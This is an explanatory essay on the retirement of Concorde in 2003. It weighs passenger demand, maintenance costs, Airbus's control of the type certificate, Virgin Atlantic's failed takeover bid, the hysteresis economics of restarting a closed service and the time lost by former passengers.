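It is hard to tell how many passengers stayed away because of the crash. British Airways kept flying for three weeks after it, but there was then no scheduled service until after the September 11 attacks. Any difference in passenger numbers before and after the break therefore combines the effects of the crash, the attacks and the recession.

The general fall in premium travel could account for most of the Concorde passengers Air France lost early on. Its Concorde traffic fell by 42 per cent after the return to service, not much more than the 37 per cent fall Bannister gave for premium travel. The comparison is loose, since his figure dates from April 2003 and Air France lost some passengers because it offered fewer flights. But it suggests that few people kept flying at premium fares and avoided only Concorde.

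The rush for tickets after the airlines announced in April 2003 that they would retire Concorde also suggests that fear was not the main problem. The Times reported that British Airways sold 1,000 discount tickets in a day and that Air France's flights were soon at least 70 per cent full. Lowe took this as proof of Concorde's popularity, but many of these passengers probably wanted a last chance to fly on it and may have had little in common with the executives who used to cross the Atlantic every month.

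New technical faults may have put off some of those regulars. In a question to the French government, the deputy Jean-Pierre Blazy listed several that the press had reported on the two airlines' Concordes since October 2002, including cracks in a window, an engine problem and the loss of part of a control surface (the Assemblée nationale's *Question orale n° 258*). In January 2003 a fault in the movable nose stopped one aircraft from going supersonic. None of these faults caused an accident, but they would have worried passengers who remembered Gonesse.

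The attacks and the recession are even harder to separate, because they kept the same business travellers at home at the same time. The decline in early 2003 is easier to explain, because it came 16 months after Concorde's return, so neither the crash nor the attacks can have been its immediate cause. Spinetta blamed the worsening economy for the drop in business travel, but his own figures suggest the war contributed too. Rod Eddington, the chief executive of British Airways, said the retirement was not a direct result of the war.

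The crash most clearly damaged the airlines' finances. They lost more than a year of Concorde revenue and paid for repairs, and they had counted on full aircraft to earn the money back. By March 2003 British Airways had modified five of its seven Concordes and shelved the work on the other two, just as the manufacturer was forecasting higher maintenance costs.

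## Why did maintenance costs end the service in 2003, and who decided?

On 19 February 2003 an Air France Concorde flying from New York to Paris lost about 16 tonnes of fuel through a cracked pipe and had to land at Halifax in Canada. Soon afterwards Air France and British Airways met Airbus, which had taken over Concorde from its original manufacturers, to work out what maintenance would cost over the next few years. Airbus's forecast was about £40 million higher than the airlines had expected. On 10 April both airlines announced they would retire the aircraft.

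Engineers close to Air France told Learmount and Mackenzie that the leak was a key factor in the decision. Air France said the leak played no part in it, and Rolls-Royce thought the fault was unlikely to recur. British Airways said that a review of costs and the need for reliability hastened decisions already under consideration. Reliability mattered because passengers paid thousands of pounds to save four hours, and an unplanned landing in Nova Scotia would lose them that time.

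### The cost of a small fleet

Concorde's support costs had always been spread over a tiny fleet, and by 2003 only 12 aircraft were left. Airbus had to employ engineers who knew the design, keep suppliers able to make the parts, and check that every change was safe, no matter how few aircraft were flying.

The cockpit door is a good example. After the September 11 attacks, the United States required airliners to have reinforced doors. Mike Bannister of British Airways told FlightGlobal that a new door cost as little as $25,000 on a Boeing and $300,000 on Concorde. The CAA's *Introduction of Reinforced Cockpit Door, Surround and Lock System*, the British regulator's approval of the design, shows some of the work behind that price. Airbus had to produce a compliance plan and a set of design documents. The door also required eight revisions to the flight manual and changes to the maintenance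 manual, the parts list and the electrical load analysis. A fleet of a thousand aircraft would have needed much the same paperwork. The armoured door surround needed a separate approval.

Parts were also expensive. Jim O'Sullivan, British Airways' technical director, told FlightGlobal that every Concorde was "effectively hand-built", so a tank lining made for one aircraft might not fit the same place in another. When the movable nose of a British Airways Concorde was damaged in 1995, the airline replaced it with the nose from a stored Concorde. A new one would have cost about £2 million, according to a 1996 article by Andrew Doyle. The engine manufacturers had made a large stock of spare parts at the start of the programme, but Concorde stayed in service longer than they had planned for, so they had to make many parts again in small, costly batches.

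Concorde also flew so little that each flight had to cover a large share of the fixed costs. Air France's whole Concorde fleet flew 1,812 hours in 2002, according to the transport minister's answer to the Assemblée nationale. A single Boeing 747 flew 4,000 to 5,000 hours a year. In the 1990s, each hour of Concorde flight required 22 hours of maintenance, more than three times as many as a 747, according to The Independent's *Ailing Concorde will have to keep flying for another 20 years*.

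If one airline stopped flying Concorde, the other would pay all the shared costs. Suppose these were £12 million a year, or £1 million for each of the 12 aircraft. Without Air France's five, the shared costs for each of British Airways' seven would be £1.71 million, a rise of 71 per cent. If only the aircraft in flying condition count (four French and five British), the rise is 80 per cent. Total maintenance costs per aircraft would rise by less, because costs such as tyres and routine labour depend on how much each aircraft flies.

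Air France quoted a 72 per cent rise in its own maintenance costs. Bannister attributed part of the rise to new mandatory equipment such as the doors. Learmount and Mackenzie's sources at Air France expected terrain warning systems and other compulsory upgrades to cost $40 million for the airline's four working Concordes.

### What Airbus told the airlines

Reports differ on what the £40 million forecast covered. Bannister said that Airbus expected maintenance costs "over the next few years" to be £40 million above "airline projections", which could mean the projections of one airline or both. The Times reported that Airbus had told British Airways it would have to spend £40 million over the next two to five years. The figure was therefore probably for British Airways alone, or £8 million to £20 million a year.

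It was also probably an addition to the existing bill, as Bannister said, not the total. In *Concorde decision was the right one, says former BA boss* (Creedy, 2018), Rod Eddington, British Airways' chief executive at the time of the retirement, recalled that Airbus's new schedule added £20 million to a maintenance programme that already cost more than £50 million. The article gives no period for either figure, but if he meant annual costs, the increase would come to £40 million over two years.

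British Airways might have been able to cover the extra cost. It flew one return trip a day to New York, or about 730 flights a year, so the extra cost was roughly £11,000 to £27,000 a flight. Two to six more passengers paying full fare would have covered that. In late 2001 FlightGlobal put the airline's break-even point at about 40 passengers a flight, and The Times reported that it was selling just under half its 100 seats before the announcement. On these figures, British Airways needed 42 to 46 passengers a flight and had slightly more.

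But the margin was thin and may not have existed. Many passengers paid less than the full fare. The estimate of 40 dates from a time when the airline was planning two return flights a day, which would have spread the fixed costs over more flights. Eddington recalled that Concorde had only 20 passengers on the day of the announcement, and that this was not unusual.

Air France's departure would also have raised British Airways' costs. If the airlines split the shared costs by number of aircraft, British Airways paid £5.8 million of every £10 million and would have had to pay all of it once Air France left. It is unclear whether Airbus's forecast already included this increase.

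### Were the aircraft worn out?

In April 2003 Noël Forgeard, Airbus's chief executive, said that Concorde's "maintenance regime is increasing fast with age". The aircraft still had years of structural life left.

Repeated flights weaken an airframe by causing small cracks in the metal, so regulators limited each Concorde to 6,700 "reference flights". A transatlantic trip with a take-off weight above 170 tonnes counted as one reference flight, and a short flight with a light load counted as half.

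The limit came from the Farnborough test rig, where engineers had simulated just over 20,000 flights by the time the test ended in 1983. There had been no major failure, so the limit reflected the length of the test rather than how long a Concorde could last. The regulators assumed that a failure would have happened the next day and divided the total by three for safety. Doyle reported that the usual divisor for subsonic aircraft was about 2.5, which would have allowed around 8,000 flights.

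In the 1990s British Airways paid the manufacturers to find out whether the aircraft could safely fly more. Their engineers fitted nearly 40 strain gauges to one Concorde for three months and used the readings to check computer models of the whole structure. They reviewed 356 important structural parts, and they deliberately damaged large sections and loaded them repeatedly to see how the damage spread. They first identified 28 areas that might need modification, but concluded that none did. The regulators agreed in principle to raise the limit to 8,500 reference flights, with changes only to the inspections.

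Corrosion, a common problem in old aircraft, hardly affected Concorde, because the heat of supersonic flight dried out the airframe. Concordes had also flown far less than other airliners of their age. David Learmount told BBC News (*Ageing luxury jet*, 2000) that this made a 25-year-old Concorde more like a five-year-old aircraft.

Published dates for the end of Concorde's life range from 2005 to 2016, mainly because they refer to different aircraft and different limits. According to Learmount, British Airways' busiest Concorde could have flown until at least 2005 under the new limit, while BBC News gave 2006 for the fleet at the rate of use before the crash. The grounding and the reduced timetable then slowed the use of the remaining flights. Flight International reported in 2001 that British Airways had postponed its next life-extension work from 2006 by at least two years, which may be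 why some accounts say the aircraft could have flown until at least 2009.

British Airways' youngest Concorde could have lasted until about 2014 without another extension of its flight limit. The airline hoped to raise the limit again, to 11,500 reference flights, and keep flying until 2016. Air France's Concordes were expected to fly until around 2015, according to concordereference.fr (2021). These dates were plans that depended on further work or on how much each aircraft flew, and no regulator had approved the whole fleet to fly that long.

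Air France had even less reason to worry about structural life. In 1996 it did not expect its busiest Concorde to reach the original limit of 6,700 until 2005, and the grounding would have delayed this. The airline therefore probably retired its fleet before any aircraft reached that limit. If British Airways had wanted another extension, it would probably have had to pay for it alone, as it had in the 1990s.

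The aircraft were still getting harder to maintain. The Independent reported that three British Airways Concordes had lost large sections of their rudders in flight since 1989, and that replacements had cost £5 million. All seven of the airline's Concordes had hairline cracks in their wings, and it withdrew one in July 2000, the day before the Gonesse crash, because its cracks had grown. The life-extension programme also added work, since engineers had to inspect the structure more closely to justify the higher limit. Forgeard could therefore be right that age made the aircraft more expensive to maintain, even though the airframes were sound.

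Neither the British nor the French government thought Concorde had to stop flying for technical reasons. In January 2003 a British minister called its service life "a commercial decision" and said that modifications could extend it (Hansard (2003)). On 2 April, eight days before the retirement was announced, the French transport minister told parliament that Air France was technically able to keep flying Concorde. He said that eight of the airline's 590 Concorde flights in 2002 had ended in an aborted take-off, a return or a diversion.

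### Why the airlines needed Airbus

Airbus held Concorde's type certificate, so neither airline could keep flying the aircraft without Airbus's support. When a fault appears in service, the regulators can order every operator to fix it, and the certificate holder has to work out the fix and supply instructions. If the holder stops supporting the design, it returns the certificate to the regulators and they ground the aircraft, according to Heritage Concorde's *Concorde Type Certificate and Airworthiness*.

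EASA (2024), the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls an aircraft without a certificate holder an "orphan". Under its present rules, such an aircraft cannot receive a certificate of airworthiness. Britain and France supervised Concorde through their own regulators when the airlines decided to retire it, but those regulators also relied on the manufacturer. For instance, the approval of the cockpit door by Britain's CAA names Airbus as applicant and design organisation.

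A company can hold an aircraft's certificate without having built the aircraft. Airbus had received Concorde's certificate from the British and French manufacturers and could have passed it on, but according to Heritage Concorde's *Concorde Retirement 2003*, it was unwilling to. Keeping the certificate gave Airbus a veto over every Concorde, including those owned by British Airways.

### Three statements on one day

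British Airways' *Concorde announcement* (2003) presented the retirement as the airline's own decision, made "for commercial reasons". Passenger revenue was falling and maintenance costs were rising. Talks with Airbus had confirmed the need for an "enhanced maintenance programme", and the airline could not justify the investment. The announcement did not mention Air France.

British Airways also wrote off £84 million. *Form 20-F* (2004), its annual report to American regulators, attributes £58 million of this to modifications and reusable spare parts, and £26 million to other stock. This was a sunk cost, so it was not a reason to keep flying, but it was still embarrassing. It reduced the group's pre-tax profit that year from £219 million to £135 million.

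Air France (2003) blamed a growing gap between costs and revenue. Its chairman, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, said Concorde had come to lose a lot of money for structural reasons. Unlike British Airways, Air France said it had made the decision in close association with Airbus. It set aside €59 million for the closure, according to a results statement reposted on PPRuNe, a pilots' forum.

Both airlines' statements quoted Forgeard, who said that Airbus understood and respected their decision. He promised support until the last flight.

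### Who decided?

Three weeks later British Airways' chairman, Lord Marshall, blamed the French. He told The Times that Airbus had refused to support Concorde after October, and that refusing would have been much harder if Air France and British Airways had stood together. Without the refusal, he said, "We might well have considered continuing". The newspaper went further than his own words, reporting that the French side had "forced" British Airways to retire Concorde. It also reported his view that Airbus wanted to move its Concorde staff to more profitable work.

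Forgeard partly confirmed this account in May. He told FlightGlobal that Airbus would "absolutely not" support Concorde for any other operator. He said the aircraft was not unsafe, but that Airbus would have to charge an unrealistic amount to support it.

Most of these claims are compatible. All three companies agreed that maintenance was becoming more expensive, and both airlines said that revenue was falling. Airbus could in effect refuse support by naming a price that nobody would pay. Marshall's complaint about Air France also makes sense, because the fleet was so small that Air France's departure made British Airways' aircraft more expensive to support. British Airways told Learmount and Mackenzie as much, and said that the meeting with Airbus had been the deciding factor.

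The accounts conflict over whether British Airways had a choice. On 10 April the airline said it had weighed the costs and decided to stop, and Forgeard said he respected the decision. If Airbus had already ruled out further support, as Marshall later claimed, British Airways could only choose how to announce the end. The airline's statement that it could not justify the investment is also hard to reconcile with Marshall's suggestion that it might have invested.

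Marshall had a reason to change the emphasis. By May, British Airways was under public pressure to hand its Concordes to Virgin Atlantic, and a refusal by Airbus made it easier to say no. Virgin's chairman, Richard Branson, asked Marshall on live television whether British Airways had pressed Airbus to refuse, and Marshall denied it. Airbus also had a reason to let the airlines take responsibility for retiring a national icon. Eddington had less to gain by 2018, although he too had a reputation to protect. He still defended the retirement as his own decision and called the logic irrefutable.

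Most likely, Air France wanted to stop because it was losing tens of millions of euros a year, and Airbus did not want to support seven aircraft for one customer. British Airways might have carried on if the other two had been willing, but it did not think Concorde was worth fighting over. A record of the meeting in early 2003 could show whether Airbus refused outright or first offered a price, and whether Air France had already decided.

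Jock Lowe, who had helped run British Airways' Concorde operation, thought the airline should have fought to keep the aircraft flying. He told The Times that the 1962 treaty obliged Britain and France to keep supporting Concorde even if one of them wanted to withdraw. His argument was weak because a private airline could not easily have invoked a treaty between two governments.

The British government showed no wish to invoke it either. In July 2003 a minister told Parliament that airlines would determine the demand for supersonic travel, and that British Airways believed its Concordes needed to retire (Hansard). The French government told the Assemblée nationale in August that Air France was free to choose its fleet, and that the two airlines had made the decision together.

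## Could the decision have been undone?

For several months after the retirement was announced in April 2003, some Concordes were still in flying condition, with trained crews and a manufacturer supporting the design. During that time Virgin Atlantic, a rival of British Airways on the London–New York route, tried to take over the British aircraft.

### Virgin Atlantic's offers

Virgin's founder, Richard Branson, made his first offer the day after the announcement. He asked British Airways for its take-off and landing slots and for the aircraft at £1 each, which he said was what the airline had paid. In the statement carried by Breaking Travel News, *Branson Comments on Concorde*, he said he first wanted to see the full operating figures, to judge whether Virgin's lower costs could make the service profitable, and admitted, "This might come to nothing".

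British Airways would not show Branson the figures, according to Accountancy Age's *Branson digs in heels over Concorde accounts*. Its chairman, Lord Marshall, replied that the review with the manufacturers had found no realistic prospect of Concorde flying after October, "whether by us or any other operator". He also disputed the price of £1, saying in Breaking Travel News' *British Airways Response to Virgin Concorde* that the airline had paid over £155 million for its Concordes and invested more than £1 billion in the operation since. But the government had written off the purchase price in 1979, so Branson had a point in saying taxpayers had paid for the aircraft. A minister later put Britain's total public spending on Concorde at £1,062 million after receipts (Hansard, 2003).

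Branson also claimed that Virgin had a right to the aircraft. He first said the Conservative government had promised that any other British company could operate Concorde if it wanted to. He later described this as a clause in the agreement that privatised British Airways. The government denied that the clause existed, and the minister Norman Lamont did not mention one when he summarised the 1984 settlement in Parliament (Hansard, 1984). His summary may have omitted it, and a minister could have made the promise informally, but an informal promise would have been of little use against the legal owner.

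In May the trade and industry secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Branson that disposing of the aircraft was not a matter for the government. According to Business Report's *Branson vows to pursue Concorde* (2003), Branson replied that it would be a scandal to scrap Concorde when another airline was willing to fly it, and said he was ready to appeal to the prime minister. He thought the aircraft could fly for another 25 years, more than a decade longer than British Airways had ever hoped.

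In June Branson raised his offer to £1 million for each of the five working aircraft, including spares, and asked for the two grounded ones free. In *Come fly with me*, Branson (2003) wrote that Virgin would fly to New York, Barbados and Dubai. Dubai was a doubtful choice because it is close to Bahrain, where British Airways could not sustain a Concorde service. British Airways turned him down the same weekend. "The aircraft are not for sale," its spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Virgin Bid to Acquire Concorde Won’t Fly*. Virgin's spokesman thought British Airways feared losing its Concorde passengers to a competitor. By October Branson described his final offer as "over £5 million".

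Some observers doubted that Branson expected to succeed. Pitcher (2003), in *Branson starts kicking BA in the crown jewels*, thought he was more likely trying to embarrass British Airways. The bid gave Virgin months of cheap publicity. But Branson could also have been sincere, and his motives do not settle whether Virgin could have run the service.

### Could Virgin have run Concorde?

The price of the aircraft was a minor obstacle. Airbus forecast £40 million in extra maintenance costs, eight times what Virgin was offering for the fleet. Virgin might have spent less than British Airways on staff and sales, but it could not have cut the bills from Airbus and Rolls-Royce, and because Air France had stopped flying Concorde, Virgin would have had to pay all the shared costs itself.

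Jock Lowe, who had helped run Concorde for British Airways, supported Virgin's bid. In the Times article reproduced by Heritage Concorde, he said that Virgin had the marketing flair to make the service work and could draw on recently retired engineers. British Airways had been close to breaking even, so a well-promoted service to New York might have covered its costs for a few years. Checking whether this was realistic would have required the accounts that British Airways withheld.

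Virgin would also have needed the approval of the British regulator, the CAA. An airline that wants to add a new type of aircraft to its operating certificate has to show that it has the engineers and crews to run it safely. Virgin had never flown Concorde and had about six months to prepare.

British Caledonian, then Britain's second airline, had faced the same problem in the late 1970s when it considered flying Concorde from Gatwick to Lagos and Atlanta. It planned to lease two aircraft and have British Airways or Air France maintain them, but dropped the plan when oil prices rose in 1979. Virgin would have needed similar help from British Airways, which would not even show it the accounts.

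The biggest obstacle was Airbus, which had refused either to support another operator or to pass on the type certificate. According to Heritage Concorde's *The Civil Aviation Authority & Concorde RTF (Return to flight)*, the CAA later told enthusiasts that anyone applying to fly a retired Concorde would need a design authority, "preferably Airbus", that understood in detail how the aircraft had been certified. The applicant would also need support from the holder of the engine's certificate and from other major suppliers, such as the maker of the landing gear. The CAA would consider an application and would normally refuse only if the applicant could not meet its requirements.

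The word "preferably" allowed for another company. Branson wanted to bring in BAE Systems, the successor to Concorde's British manufacturer, and Qinetiq, a defence research company. But either would have needed the design records, which Airbus held. The British and French governments might have pressed Airbus, since Lamont had told Parliament in 1984 that the 1962 treaty would remain in force, but neither wanted to.

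Virgin's bid therefore could not have worked unless Airbus agreed to keep supporting the aircraft, and Virgin could not force it to. If Airbus had offered support at a price Virgin could afford, a small service might have lasted until the aircraft reached their flight limits, but it was never likely to last the 25 years Branson had mentioned.

### From airliners to exhibits

Air France disposed of its Concordes quickly. It flew its last passengers on 31 May 2003 and delivered one aircraft to the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 12 June, under an agreement it had signed in 1989. Another went to a German museum for €1, and the museum removed the wings and tail fin to move it by barge and road. One Concorde was in the middle of a major overhaul when the airline announced the retirement, and mechanics reassembled only its outer shell, for display.

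In June Branson proposed that, if British Airways refused to sell, a charitable trust should keep at least two Concordes flying on charters and a few scheduled services. Virgin would give the trust £1 million, according to Travel News Asia's *Branson outlines alternative plans to keep Concorde flying* (2003). In a Spectator article dated 28 June, he wrote that he wanted the trust to have the French aircraft too. Air France had flown its last Concorde to Toulouse the day before.

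British Airways ended its passenger service on 24 October. Six days later it announced that it would retire all seven of its Concordes to museums and airports. Its chief executive, Rod Eddington, told FlightGlobal that the airline had studied with Airbus whether one Concorde could keep flying for display, and had found the technical and financial challenges "absolutely prohibitive". Branson called the study a smokescreen. In Travel News Asia's *Sir Richard Branson calls on Government to help protect British Icon* (2003), he asked ministers to block the export of the aircraft and force British Airways to meet him. Hewitt told Parliament on 10 November that where the aircraft went was up to their legal owner. One Concorde had already left for Seattle, and another left for New York that day.

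British Airways refused £5 million for its Concordes and then gave them away, according to TravelMole's *Concorde's final resting places* (2003). This made commercial sense, because a museum would not compete with the airline for passengers or need Airbus to support the aircraft. The last flight of any Concorde, on 26 November 2003, took the youngest one back to Filton, near Bristol, where it was assembled.

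The airline drained the hydraulic fluid from its Concordes, and the regulator withdrew their certificates of airworthiness. The New York museum's aircraft had its engines removed to save weight. Christie's auctioned parts and souvenirs from the French fleet in Paris on 15 November. Bonhams held a British sale in London on 1 December, which included a nose cone and raised about £750,000, mostly for charity.

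The people who knew how to run Concorde also moved on. It was the last British Airways aircraft to carry a flight engineer, so its flight engineers could not do the same job on another of the airline's aircraft. The mechanics' licences to work on Concorde eventually expired.

### Restoration estimates and campaigns

In 2004 Lowe estimated that it would cost £10–15 million to make the Concorde at Filton airworthy again, about what British Airways had spent on new cabins during the grounding. The estimate covered one aircraft rather than a service, and that aircraft had flown only months earlier and was in better condition than most. British Airways, which still owned it, said its Concordes would not fly again because Airbus would not support them.

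Enthusiasts kept trying to get a Concorde flying again. In 2010 a British and a French group began inspecting the engines of one at Le Bourget, near Paris, hoping to fly it at displays. In September 2015 Club Concorde, a group of former captains, charterers and fans, said it had raised £120 million to return an aircraft to flight. Ashworth (2015) reported that the group hoped to fly it at air shows as soon as 2019. The group also wanted to make a second Concorde a tourist attraction beside the Thames, with a restaurant serving dishes from the old in-flight menu, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The cost of nostalgia for Concorde aircraft fans*.

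The £120 million seems to have consisted of offers. Gear Patrol's *The Concorde May Never Fly Again. Here’s Why* reported that two merchant banks and an American businessman had each offered £40 million. The target date of 2019 passed without a flight.

Lowe had helped to found Club Concorde, but he told Gear Patrol that the plan was unrealistic. He said that Airbus still held the design records and would not risk its reputation on an old aircraft. "So you haven't got a starting point," he said. Even with the records, engineers would have to remake and replace thousands of hydraulic seals in the flying controls, engine intakes and landing gear, and the factories that had made the parts no longer existed. Regulators would also want the new parts tested, and the original flight testing had taken seven years.

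One retired supersonic airliner did fly again. In the 1990s, NASA and other American and Russian organisations restored a Tupolev Tu-144, the Soviet rival to Concorde, as a flying laboratory. The project reportedly cost $350 million, even though it had the support of the Russian aircraft industry and did not have to carry passengers. That is well over Club Concorde's £120 million (about $186 million at the time).

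### Why a closed service stays closed

Economists use the word hysteresis for a change that does not reverse when the conditions that caused it reverse. Avinash Dixit (1989) showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* how this can happen to a business even when everyone involved acts rationally.

Suppose that a service costs *w* a year to run, *k* to start and *l* to close, and that the interest rate is *r*. In the simplest case, the operator expects this year's revenue to continue indefinitely. Starting the service is then worthwhile only if the yearly surplus is larger than the interest on the starting cost, so revenue must be above *w + rk*. Once the service is running, the operator has already spent *k*, and closes only if the yearly loss is larger than the interest on the closing cost, so revenue must be below *w − rl*. When revenue is between these two levels, the operator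 neither closes a running service nor restarts a closed one.

Uncertainty widens the gap. Dixit assumed that revenue changes unpredictably. An operator that is losing money may then keep going, because revenue might recover and closing would mean paying *k* to start again. Someone considering starting a service also has a reason to wait, in case revenue falls soon after they have paid. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when the costs of starting and closing were small. In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), he used the same reasoning to explain why firms often accept long periods of losses before leaving a market.

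The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Concorde's accounts. A service costs £100 million a year to run, £200 million to start and £20 million to close, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The second row applies Dixit's full model to revenue that has no long-term trend but typically moves by about 20 per cent a year.

| What the operator expects | Closes if revenue falls below | Starts if revenue rises above |
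|---|---|---|
| Revenue stays at its present level | £98 million | £120 million |
| Revenue moves unpredictably | £71 million | £170 million |

Suppose the service normally has revenue of £110 million a year and makes a profit of £10 million. A slump then cuts its revenue by about 40 per cent, to £65 million, and the operator closes it, even after allowing for uncertainty about the future. A few years later demand recovers completely. The service would be earning £110 million and making a profit again if the operator had kept it going. But the closure is permanent, because nobody will start a new service unless it would earn at least £120 million a year, or £170 million if the future is uncertain.

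The model fits the airlines' behaviour fairly well. In 2001 they still had their crews, aircraft and manufacturer, so resuming flights cost little compared with starting from nothing, and they had good reason to wait for passengers to return. After 2003 restarting would have cost much more. Most of British Airways' £84 million write-off recorded money the airline had already spent, so it was not a large closing cost in Dixit's sense.

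In the model, anyone who pays *k* can start again, but no payment could restart Concorde without Airbus's consent, and the work needed grew as the aircraft stood idle. Running costs had also risen, and a recovery in business travel would not have reduced the maintenance bill, so the service might have stayed closed even if restarting had been free. Hysteresis therefore does not fully explain Concorde's absence, but it does explain why nobody could put the aircraft back into service to find out whether it would be profitable.

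British ministers tried for almost twenty years to stop Concorde and failed. After the airlines decided to retire it, every aircraft that could still fly reached its museum or final parking place within eight months. The retirement was then harder to reverse than any earlier decision to keep Concorde had been.

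## What was lost, and did people accept it?

Few people had ever flown on Concorde, and its retirement made their journey about four hours longer. The retirement also upset people who had never been on board, and it pleased many who lived under the flight path in New York.

### How many people flew

British Airways counted more than 2.5 million Concorde passengers between 1976 and 2003, or about 93,000 a year. This total counts the same person again for each journey. The broadcaster David Frost told Kamp (2003), who wrote about the retirement for Vanity Fair, that he had made around 20 return trips a year since 1977, which comes to about 1,000 journeys.

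Passenger numbers also fell steeply over the period the average covers. Before the crash, British Airways flew to New York and back twice a day with about 80 passengers on each flight, or about 117,000 a year. Air France carried about 45,000 more. In 2002 British Airways made only one return flight a day, with perhaps 50 passengers on each flight, and the two airlines together carried only about 62,500 people a year. Concorde had therefore lost more than half its passengers before the airlines announced its retirement.

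Concorde carried a tiny share of air passengers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *International Aviation Developments Series* (2004) counts 51.7 million passengers on nonstop flights between the United States and Europe in 2000 and 43.2 million in 2002. British Airways' Concorde passengers in an average year were equivalent to about one in 560 of the 2000 total and one in 470 of the 2002 total. Airlines worldwide carried just over 1.6 billion scheduled passengers in 2003, according to FlightGlobal, about 17,000 times as many as British Airways carried on Concorde in an average year.

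Concorde mattered more on its own routes. In 2002 it carried roughly 1.4 per cent of the 2.58 million passengers between Kennedy Airport and Heathrow, and 2.5 per cent of the million or so between Kennedy and Paris Charles de Gaulle. But a quarter of all seats between Kennedy and Heathrow were empty that year. About 820,000 of those empty seats were on other aircraft, more than 20 for every passenger British Airways' Concordes carried on the route.

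People could therefore still fly across the Atlantic, though more slowly, and total traffic did not suffer. The number of passengers flying between the United States and the rest of the world rose 12 per cent in the first full year without Concorde, from 125.7 million in the 2003 edition of the American figures to 141.3 million in the 2004 edition. Air travel was recovering from a slump, and Concorde had carried too few passengers to affect the total either way.

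### The value of four hours

Concorde saved four hours a crossing, or about 370,000 hours a year for its 93,000 passengers. Shared among everyone who flew between the United States and Europe in 2002, that would be 31 seconds each, but regular passengers saved much more. Frost's 20 return trips would have taken him an extra 160 hours a year on ordinary jets, or four working weeks.

Governments put a price on travellers' time when they decide whether a new road or runway is worth building. Frankel (2003), in *Revised Departmental Guidance Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, set the American rates in the year Concorde retired. Under this guidance, an hour of a business traveller's time is worth what the traveller earns in an hour, which averaged $40.10 for air passengers in 2000 prices. The guidance divides annual income by 2,000 working hours, so that rate corresponds to an income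 of about $80,000 a year.

Concorde's passengers usually earned more. By the same method, an hour is worth $200 to an executive earning $400,000 a year and $500 to one earning $1 million. The table shows the value of the lost time at all three rates.

| Crossings a year | Hours lost | At $40 an hour | At $200 an hour | At $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 (both airlines, 2002) | 250,000 | $10 million | $50 million | $125 million |
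| 93,000 (British Airways' average) | 370,000 | $15 million | $74 million | $185 million |
| 160,000 (both airlines, before the crash) | 640,000 | $26 million | $128 million | $320 million |

A reasonable central estimate for the service that the airlines actually gave up in 2003 is $50 million a year. Frankel's guidance also allows analysts to vary the business rate between 80 and 120 per cent of earnings, which gives a range of $40 million to $60 million. The assumption about income affects the estimate much more than the choice of rate does.

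The fares provide a rough check. In 1996 Concorde cost £458 more than subsonic first class. If those were return fares, passengers paid about £57, or $90, for each of the eight hours they saved. That is twice the official rate but less than half of $200. This figure may be too low, because these passengers also gave up the space and comfort of first class, and anyone who would otherwise have flown in a cheaper cabin paid far more for the time. But most passengers were not spending their own money. Jock Lowe of British Airways told Kamp that 80 per cent of them did not know the fare, because an assistant or travel company had booked the ticket. The fares are better evidence of what companies would pay than of how much passengers valued their time.

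The table also counts every extra hour in the air as wasted. Gérard Blanc, an executive vice president of Airbus, told Kamp that time would matter less on large new aircraft, because passengers could rest, work and even shower on board. If they could make good use of half the extra time, the loss would be half as large. But a passenger can also lose more than four hours by taking a slower flight. When British Airways had two Concorde flights a day in each direction, a London businessman could attend a morning meeting in New York and sleep at home that night. On an ordinary jet, he would have needed a hotel or a night on the plane.

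The figures in the table are gross losses. Passengers who switched to a cheaper ticket lost time but saved the difference in fare, so their net loss was smaller.

### What the passengers did instead

Concorde's regular passengers had already managed without it for 15 months when it was grounded after the crash. Kingsley-Jones reported in 2002 that they had changed their travel and working arrangements, and that British Airways knew it had lost business as a result. Some came back gratefully when flights resumed, but others did not, though the recession may have kept them away as much as any new habit.

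The best-documented substitute for Concorde is an ordinary flight. The fashion designer Marc Jacobs, who had flown Concorde between Paris and New York one to three times a month, switched to subsonic flights after Air France stopped the service. He told Kamp that he used to arrive by eight in the morning ready to work, but now arrived at noon feeling "funky".

Many companies had given up Concorde before they had to. Mike Bannister of British Airways said that major corporate customers had started writing it out of their travel policies. Rod Eddington, the airline's chief executive, explained in a radio interview quoted in CBS News' *Au Revoir, Concorde* that senior executives who were laying off staff felt it was inconsistent to be seen boarding the plane. These customers took slower flights to look frugal, and they could have gone back to Concorde in a better year if it had still been flying.

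The richest passengers may have already moved to private jets. Kamp recalls Rupert Murdoch, George Soros and other tycoons talking shop on Concorde in the 1980s, before the arrival of the Gulfstream V, a private jet that can cross oceans. A private jet flies slower than sound, but it leaves when its owner is ready and can use a quieter airport, which makes up for some of the lost time. Kamp mentions this only in passing and does not say how many people switched.

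The case for flat beds is weaker. Blanc was predicting what passengers would want while trying to sell a very large aircraft. Chuck Yeager, the first pilot to fly faster than sound, told Kamp that he preferred a 747 to Concorde's cramped cabin, but he had been on Concorde only once, as a guest. Neither man's view is evidence that regular customers chose a bed over an early arrival.

Some executives may also have replaced trips with telephone or video meetings, which would fit the new working arrangements that Kingsley-Jones described, but he does not say that anyone did. To find out, a researcher would need the travel records of the same executives before and after 2000.

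### Champagne in Queens

People who lived near Kennedy Airport had nothing to replace when Concorde retired. Kamp reports that it produced about 119 decibels at take-off, compared with 90 or less for most aircraft. In Howard Beach, a Queens neighbourhood under the flight path, people complained that it rattled their pictures and set off car alarms. Residents protested in August 2001, as the airlines prepared to bring Concorde back after the crash, according to a local newspaper report (Scheinbart, 2001, *Concorde's return angers SE Queens*).

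Concorde's opponents in New York were delighted when it retired. *Weiner, experts celebrate demise of Concorde route* (Newman, 2003) quotes several of them. Allan Greene, of the campaign group Sane Aviation for Everyone, said "Good riddance." Anthony Weiner, the local congressman, had introduced a bill to ban Concorde from the United States and said it should have been grounded long ago. Carol Berman, a former state senator, thought the end had come 25 years late. She had led the demonstrations against Concorde in the 1970s, including a motorcade of 500 cars that drove at five miles an hour and nearly shut down Kennedy Airport.

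A community official said he did not think anyone in the Rockaways, the peninsula south of the airport, would miss Concorde, according to QNS's *Concorde permanently grounded* (2003). QNS's *The Concorde’s Troubled* (2003) reported that residents and elected officials met in a Howard Beach park at 7 a.m. on the day of the last flight to drink a champagne toast.

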